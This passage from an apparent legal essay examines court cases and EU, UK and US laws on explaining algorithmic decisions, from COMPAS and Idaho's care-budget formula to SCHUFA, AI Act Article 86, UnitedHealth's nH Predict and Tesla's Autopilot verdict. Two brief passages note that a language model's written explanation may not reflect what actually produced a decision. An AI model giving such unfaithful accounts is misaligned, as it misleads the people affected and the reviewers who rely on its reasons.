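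- the company has kept the weights secret
- the scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated them for Wisconsin
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

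Loomis could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he could not find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight. Cen and colleagues object that someone who sees only their own answers and score can't tell whether the result reflects their own history, an effect of the group they belong to, or a mismatch between the national sample and local offenders. The warnings alert a judge that such errors can happen but don't help a defendant show that one did. *Loomis* is also a weak guide to cases where a score matters more, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

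### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal judge in the Southern District of Texas was less willing to accept a secret calculation in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). A union and nine teachers challenged scores from the software company SAS, whose program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the statewide average. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

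SAS would not show its software to the teachers or even to the district, which did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having much more access than any teacher. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the rerun could change every other teacher's score.

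Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had been able to cross-examine the laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that due process also entitled them to a chance to test the evidence themselves. The family of a patient in a public hospital could make a similar argument if the vendor deleted the model that had advised against intensive care.

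The district objected that the Constitution doesn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but added that those secrets didn't justify violating the district's employees' rights. He wrote that if an agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

Smith allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial but did not finally decide it. He rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A teacher whose score was misleading but correctly calculated would therefore have had a much weaker claim. Education Week (2017) reported that the scoring method put teachers of English learners and high-achieving students at risk of lower scores. The parties settled in 2017. According to the AFT,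 the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

### A formula built on bad records

In Idaho, a judge examined the calculation itself. The state pays for home and community care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. An assessor records each person's needs, and a program turns them into a yearly budget. For one woman, the program started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, and added $8,881.87 for her living situation before making further adjustments. A simple risk score uses the same kind of arithmetic. But the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

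Once the participants' lawyers could examine the tool, they found problems with its data and the budgets it produced. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho wrote that the state had started with 3,512 participants' records, but its software could use only 733. One record listed a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10 to 15% of participants, but nobody had checked the actual number. When the state still had staff reconsider the tool's budgets, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. That probably overstates the overall error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

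Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it took away participants' benefits arbitrarily, violating due process. He also held the appeal procedure unconstitutional. Officials could raise a budget to protect someone's "health and safety", but the state had never defined the phrase and gave no reasons when it refused an increase. The state also left many participants to find a volunteer to help them, although few could manage an appeal alone.

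Assessors scored each participant's abilities and behavior in a booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state would not allow the booklet at appeal hearings because the publisher feared it would be copied. Winmill held that participants could not effectively cross-examine the assessors without it, and that a protective order could deal with the publisher's concern. In the triage case, the doctor is the equivalent of the assessor, and a lawyer who can't see what the hospital entered into the model will have few useful questions to ask.

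Participants are still waiting for a fair replacement. The ACLU of Idaho says that the state has yet to implement the parties' 2016 settlement, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up. Meanwhile, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

### A victory on procedure in Arkansas

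Arkansas used a computer program to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, which nurses had previously decided. The plaintiffs said it cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of the 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The department says federal officials had approved its new care program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs.

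In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted rules allowing it. The department had not given the public adequate notice of the rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen's decision therefore did not depend on whether the algorithm was accurate or whether recipients could contest its results. The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it the same week. The trial court held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that finding, as reported in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

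### Why some challengers did better

| Case | What was at stake | Role of the software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Prison | One factor among several | Court allowed the score, with warnings |
| Houston | Teachers' jobs | A low score could justify dismissal | Due process claim survived, then a settlement |
| Idaho | Care budgets | Set each budget | Court held the tool and the appeals unconstitutional |
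| Arkansas | Hours of home care | Set the number of hours | Court barred the tool for lack of public notice |

Challengers did better when the software largely determined the result. Houston's school district also argued that its score was only one factor, but Judge Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore a score the district used to decide which teachers were ineffective. In *Loomis*, the justices accepted that the sentencing judge had other reasons for his decision. This gives a public hospital another reason to describe its model as only advisory.

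The Idaho participants also had evidence of actual errors, but gathering it took four years of litigation. Winmill awarded their lawyers $400,234.26 in fees, partly for investigating the budget tool. Loomis's expert could only point out to the judge what nobody outside the company knew, such as which population COMPAS had compared him with. A defendant awaiting sentence rarely has the time or money to find out more. As a result, Loomis learned less about his score than the Idaho participants learned about their budgets. Yet because he faced prison, the first *Mathews* factor suggests that he should have had at least as much protection.

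More recently, in January 2026, a federal judge in Florida held in *Chianne D. v. Harris* that the state's Medicaid notices violated due process because they did not adequately explain why people were losing coverage. All of these cases involved conventional software or statistical formulas. US appeals courts do not appear to have decided what reasons a government owes someone when a language model has shaped the decision. An agency could easily have the model write a detailed explanation for every notice, but if the explanation did not reflect what actually led to the decision, someone could spend an appeal rebutting the wrong reason.

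### Death sentences and undisclosed information

The U.S. Supreme Court has been stricter about secrecy when a government seeks to execute someone. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a jury had convicted a man of murdering his wife and recommended life imprisonment, but the trial judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a report with a confidential section that the defense never saw. The Court vacated the sentence. Three justices concluded that Florida had denied him due process by relying on information he "had no opportunity to deny or explain", and a fourth agreed with that reasoning. Justice White reached the same result under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments.

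Florida had argued that confidential sources speak more freely, that disclosure causes delay, and that people can trust judges to use secret information responsibly. The three justices replied that secret information may be no better than gossip, and that checking a fact is worth the delay if someone's life depends on it. They also required the record on appeal to include the full report.

Texas asks jurors in capital cases whether the defendant is likely to remain a danger to society. If prosecutors there offered a secret model's score as evidence of that danger, and the model had used an informant's statement that the defense had never seen, *Gardner* would apply almost directly. The answer is less clear if the defense has seen every input and only the weights are secret. Prosecutors would cite *Loomis*, where the justices distinguished *Gardner* because Loomis had seen his scores and could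 dispute them. But a defendant who can only deny being dangerous still can't explain the score. *Gardner* therefore seems better read as requiring disclosure of the method too, at least if the score might have influenced the sentence. *Gardner*'s rule about the record on appeal would also give the defense a strong argument for preserving the exact model version and the log of the run.

Disclosure might still not be enough, because the weights of an opaque model would hardly help the defendant explain the score. *Gardner* dealt with information that the state had hidden, and the justices had no reason to consider information that nobody understands. Justice White's opinion may be more useful, because he stressed the need to choose reliably who receives a death sentence. A judge could exclude an opaque score on that ground even if the state had disclosed everything.

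*Gardner* would not directly help the triage family even if the hospital were public, because refusing intensive care is not a punishment.

### Private hospitals and insurers

Constitutional due process binds governments and those who act for them. It generally doesn't bind private hospitals, insurers or software vendors, even if the government pays or regulates them. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), Medicaid patients objected that nursing homes had decided to move them to less intensive care without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that the decisions were private because doctors and administrators had made them on medical grounds, not under a government standard. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), it held that private insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for workers' medical treatment while reviewers considered whether it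 was necessary, because state law allowed but did not require them to withhold it.

A private hospital that followed its own triage model would be in much the same position as those nursing homes. The family might have a better argument if the state had ordered every hospital to follow a particular model during an emergency, because the state would have chosen the standard. The family could also challenge a government agency's use of a private vendor's software, as the Houston teachers did, because an agency that buys a decision tool is still responsible for its decisions.

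### State laws that fill part of the gap

Legislatures can impose duties on private companies that the Constitution doesn't, and several states have done so for health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own medical history. Texas, Maryland and Arizona passed related laws in 2025. The Texas and Maryland laws took effect that fall, and Arizona's in July 2026.

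These laws ensure a lawyer has somebody to question about a denial. A reviewer who signed hundreds of denials in an afternoon would have trouble explaining under oath how each one reflected a patient's history. The laws don't cover many employees, though, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. They also wouldn't help the triage family, since a hospital refused the care, not an insurer.

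Colorado's 2024 AI act would have covered important decisions in many fields, including health care, jobs and housing. It would have required companies to give people the main reasons for an unfavorable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump criticized the act and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the act, with the department's support. The next month, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law keeps people's rights to get an explanation, correct wrong data and have a human review the decision, but drops the broad duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

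California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to meet the main requirements. They will have to notify people in advance, explain on request how the technology was used, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A hospital could avoid them by showing that the doctor understood the model's output, reviewed it with other information, and had the authority to reject it. The underlying privacy law also exempts nonprofits and most patient records, so the rules would probably not apply to the triage case.

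Neither state lets individuals sue under these rules. A patient who was owed an explanation and didn't receive one would have to complain to a regulator, which might not take up the case.

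## The right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, private hospitals and companies can owe people an explanation of an automated decision, whereas US due process binds only governments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers most organizations that handle personal data. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right to an explanation. If the patient in the triage case had died in a German hospital, both laws could apply, but each has a gap that might exclude the case.

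### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

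The article is stricter about health data. An organization may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case. A patient who is struggling to breathe would have difficulty giving explicit consent.

The right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h). It lets people find out whether an organization has made this kind of decision about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. The controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, must answer. In the triage case, that is most likely the hospital.

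Together, these articles give the hospital a strong reason to say that the doctor made the decision. If the model decided alone, the hospital owes an explanation and may have broken the law by letting it decide. If the doctor decided, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the hospital can argue that it owes no explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

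The German court hearing her case saw that this could leave her with no one to ask, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024).

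The triage family would want the hospital's logs for this argument. Suppose the logs show that doctors followed 394 of the model's last 400 recommendations against intensive care. The family could argue that the doctors drew strongly on the model, so its recommendation was the decision. The hospital would answer that its doctors examined each patient and usually agreed with the model. It could add that *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company sold to another, while this hospital ran the model and treated the patient itself. The agreement rate alone probably can't settle the matter. Evidence that the doctor looked at the record for ten seconds before signing would be more persuasive.

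### What the explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and supplied information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that she was entitled to a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more.

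CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

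In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the expert's list. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the controller from this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

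That last suggestion amounts to a counterfactual test, which suits the triage model well. The hospital could tell the patient how much less often the model refuses someone 20 years younger with the same lungs. The model's own explanation would be a risky substitute, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The judgment leaves open what a hospital should do if nobody knows which principles the model applied. The case concerned a credit score, and someone at the agency presumably knew how it worked.

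The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a controller that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same process applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This puts a European patient in a better position than Loomis, because at least a judge or regulator can examine the secret information.

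### A second right under the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies even when the AI system did not decide alone. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone subject to a decision that an organization based on a high-risk AI system's output has this right. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person requests the explanation from the deployer, the organization that uses the system. In the triage case, the deployer is the hospital, not the vendor.

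Under Article 86, the hospital would have to explain clearly what part the model played and what the main elements of the decision were. A family could use this right to ask whether a doctor or a program refused intensive care. But the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

The right also covers only systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex lists uses in areas such as employment, credit and policing. One entry includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which seems to describe the triage model exactly.

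### Whether the triage model is on the list

However, the triage model may also be a medical device. A system can qualify as high-risk under the AI Act through Annex III, or by being a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Those laws include the EU's rules on medical devices. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing's estimate that the device route covers roughly Class IIa and above, which leaves out simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

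The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies emergency triage systems that count as such devices under Annex I and other triage systems under Annex III. Its example of an Annex III system is software that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically. The triage model uses lung function and advises on treatment, so it is probably a device of Class IIa or higher. The hospital would therefore conclude that Article 86 doesn't apply.

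The family can reply that Article 86 depends on whether Annex III lists the system, and the annex lists emergency triage systems without excluding medical devices. The draft also describes devices that fit the triage entry as "also" high-risk through Annex I, which suggests that one system can fall under both annexes. Under the hospital's reading, patients could demand an explanation when software manages the waiting room but not when a model helps decide who gets intensive care, which would be odd. The family's reading seems better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

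If the hospital were public, the family could try another entry in Annex III, which covers eligibility for essential public services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that local authorities use to distribute limited hours of home care. A model that distributes limited intensive care beds is fairly similar.

The vendor can't avoid Annex III just by requiring a doctor to approve each recommendation. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends for the system, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. The act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health.

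The focus on intended purpose gives vendors another way to avoid the triage entry. Under the guidelines, software that estimates healing times for managing hospital beds falls outside that entry. A vendor could describe its model as this kind of planning tool, and the family would then have to show from the contract or the instructions that the vendor meant it for triage.

The guidelines will not bind courts even in their final form. The Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026).

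### When Article 86 applies

Most of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. A week earlier, amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028, for medical devices and other regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that the delay affects only Chapter III of the act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right to an explanation already exists.

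The hospital could still object that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones nearly all of the first three sections of Chapter III. The first section contains the rules that define high-risk systems, and a right that depends on those rules may have no effect until they apply. The family could answer that lawmakers postponed the duties to give companies time to understand technical standards, many of them unfinished, and that a hospital needs no technical standard to explain what it did. Both readings are plausible, so for now a patient would be wise to cite the GDPR as well.

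The delay matters even if the family is right, because it postpones the act's rules on keeping logs. Until those rules apply, a hospital that kept no record of the run may not have broken the AI Act and may have little to base an explanation on.

Both laws may change again. White & Case notes that amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move the AI requirements for medical devices into the device rules. According to Eglovitch, these requirements mainly concern data governance, robustness and human oversight. Manufacturers demonstrate to an assessor that they meet them, but the requirements wouldn't give patients anyone to ask for an explanation.

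The AI Act doesn't cover systems that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The relatives of someone killed in an airstrike therefore have no claim under Article 86 against an army whose software helped select the target. The act can apply if police use the same system.

### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules don't apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organizations can now leave a much wider range of significant decisions to a machine, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond,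 contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the new rules as among the largest departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

This freedom would change little for the triage model. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) points out that the looser rules don't extend to special category data, which include health data. A British hospital that let the model decide alone would still need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis.

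Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A doctor's signature alone would presumably not count as meaningful involvement, but the law doesn't settle whether reading the recommendation and agreeing within a minute would. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both after Brexit. The UK also has no equivalent of Article 86, so if the doctor was meaningfully involved, a British patient would have no specific right to learn what part the model played.

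### Whether the rights are usable

Scholars initially disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights. The CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand why it was made.

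That ruling doesn't resolve a more practical objection that Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised in the same year. They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to do much with an explanation, so the law should not rely on individuals to keep algorithms in check. CK's case gives their argument some support. It concerned a phone contract, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favor and the CJEU's ruling, which only sent the case back to Vienna.

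Opinions of Article 86 are also mixed. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) predicts that it will add little in many cases because it overlaps with the GDPR. It also warns that companies may wrongly decide that their systems are exempt, and suggests that people might do better to ask a national court for a system's logs and technical documentation. It still argues that Article 86 is useful where a human and a machine share a decision, because the GDPR often doesn't cover such cases and people can request an explanation without going to court.

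When hospitals use AI, a clinician is usually involved in the decision too, so Article 86 should matter more in medicine than in almost any other field. If courts exclude medical devices from it, patients will lose the right to an explanation in the cases where the GDPR is least likely to help them.

Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses on the Austrian social ministry's website, offers a more hopeful view. It calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. This is probably the most realistic use of the right for the triage family. An explanation could show them whether they have a case and what to ask for next, though it wouldn't prove the case. In a German lawsuit against the vendor, it might also help make their claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure under the EU's new product liability rules.

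### A letter compared with questioning

If the patient had survived and asked the hospital for an explanation, a good letter might have said that the model advised against intensive care, that the doctor spent four minutes on the case and agreed, and that age and lung function mattered most. It might also have said how often the model would have advised against admitting a 61-year-old with the same lung function.

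The patient could get this letter without a lawyer or a lawsuit. Under the GDPR, the answer would normally be free and due within a month. Unlike Chubbs in California, the patient would not have to show why each piece of information was necessary. The hospital would also have time to check its logs and rerun the model, so the letter might be more accurate than what a doctor remembers on the witness stand two years later. The letter would also commit the hospital to an account, and a lawyer could question any witness who later contradicted it.

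But the hospital decides what goes in the letter. A lawyer questioning the doctor would ask what the doctor had thought before seeing the recommendation, and whether anyone had mentioned a shortage of beds. The patient can write back, but nobody has to answer under oath. If the letter gave feature attribution scores, the patient couldn't make the hospital's expert say which baseline the scores use.

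The letter also comes without an independent test of its accuracy. A phone company turned CK down for bad credit, but the explanation she received pointed to good credit. She noticed the contradiction only because she already knew about the refusal. A cross-examiner could have confronted the agency with it in minutes. If the triage hospital sent a plausible but false explanation, the patient might have no reason to doubt it. A data protection authority can demand the underlying information and check it, but somebody first has to persuade the authority to look.

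In the actual triage case, these rights may have come too late. The patient lived for three days after the decision, and the GDPR gives a hospital a month to answer. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, though it lets each EU country make its own rules. Italy, for example, allows relatives to exercise many of a dead person's data rights if they have family reasons that deserve protection. Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person subject to the decision and doesn't mention heirs. The family could argue that this right passed to them, but the wording offers little support.

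Germany's civil code lets heirs inspect a dead patient's medical records to pursue a financial claim, and close relatives can do so for other reasons, unless the patient would have objected. In the UK, the Access to Health Records Act 1990 gives access to anyone who may have a claim arising from the death. Under these laws, the family could get the recommendation and the doctor's notes if the hospital filed them with the patient's records. The laws don't require the hospital to explain how the model reached its recommendation.

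## Court cases about deaths in medicine, on the road, after chatbot use and in war

The triage case is invented, but families have already gone to court over deaths involving software. Their lawyers have investigated an insurer's doctors, questioned a driver and read chat logs. Courts have rarely examined software that helps armies choose targets.

### An insurer's prediction and its doctors

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, who was 91, fell at home in Wisconsin and broke his leg and ankle. His UnitedHealth insurance plan began paying for his care in a nursing facility on July 1 and stopped on July 20, on the grounds that more inpatient days were not medically necessary. His estate and other patients sued. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy when the payments stopped. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000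 a month for his care until he died in July 2023.

The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these estimates determine when coverage ended, told staff to keep stays within 1% of them (about five hours on a 20-day stay), and refused to show patients the reports because they were proprietary. UnitedHealth denies these allegations.

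The plaintiffs also say the program has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that they believe were reversed. They estimate that about 0.2% of patients appeal, a number from a study of a different type of health plan. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would give little evidence of how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

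UnitedHealth's main defense is that doctors made the decisions. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing about how the case should proceed, the company predicts that the evidence will show that "physician medical directors, not AI" denied the coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review each patient's records and, the company says, don't rely on nH Predict.

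The coordinators use the program to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. So even by the company's account, the prediction may affect when a patient's coverage is at risk.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* quotes his explanation that he "need only review insurance documents" to resolve them. Those documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the parties are disputing the defense that a human decided.

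The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs much of what they need to test their claim about nH Predict. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how the program works and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must name those developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and show how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It must also search records from before it adopted the program in 2019, because a change in practice could be evidence. The order cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the program. That fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove that the program caused the increase.

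UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs probably can't rerun Lokken's prediction. That may not matter much in a dispute about who decided to end coverage. Comparing the predicted discharge dates with the dates coverage ended would be more useful. If they nearly always matched, the doctors' independence would look doubtful. The company could answer that it schedules reviews around the predictions, and that a good prediction will often match a doctor's judgment.

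So far, two witnesses, Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler, have described the program and the doctors' work in written declarations. The plaintiffs can also question the company itself under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes an organization choose someone to testify for it on listed topics. That person must learn what the organization knows, including things they never saw. This is probably the closest a US civil case comes to cross-examining a system, although a company can't teach its witness something that nobody there understands. The individual doctors are harder to reach because there are so many denials. UnitedHealth named only the doctors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims and said thousands of employees had been involved in the rest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that naming only those doctors was not enough.

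No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care or contributed to a death. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent a larger class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after Lokken died. The list of parties in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) shows that three patients who were alive when the amended complaint was filed have since died and can no longer testify about their condition when coverage ended.

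Even a trial might not examine the deaths. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the extra amount customers paid for insurance worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. A jury could award that money without deciding whether anyone would have lived longer.

### A driver and a missing file

*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

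Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle, but he couldn't explain why Autopilot had not stopped the car.

The plaintiffs needed the car's data. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor readings and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. A forensic expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing the upload, and Tesla found the file on its servers. One of Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. According to the plaintiffs' experts, the data showed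 that the software had detected the parked SUV but had not given McGee an urgent warning.

If the plaintiffs had relied on Tesla's word, McGee's memory would have been the main account of the last few seconds. Cross-examining Tesla's employees might not have helped, because an employee can sincerely deny having a file that nobody has looked for properly. The plaintiffs got the evidence because the damaged car still existed and they could pay someone to examine its chips. A patient's family has nothing similar to examine if a vendor says it kept no log.

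The jury also heard from Tesla engineers and from outside experts, including Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised the federal road safety agency. Much of the argument was about what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in his closing argument that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. Tesla later objected to the use of Elon Musk's public claims about the system as evidence, but the judge rejected the objection (Electrek, 2026). It seems right that jurors heard those claims, because McGee's decision to look away depended on what he thought the car could do, and Tesla had helped shape that belief.

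In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages. To reach this verdict, they did not have to decide whether Tesla had deliberately hidden the file.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists it as pending. The Chamber, which represents businesses, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla. Electrek's *Florida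 AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

### What a conversation log can prove

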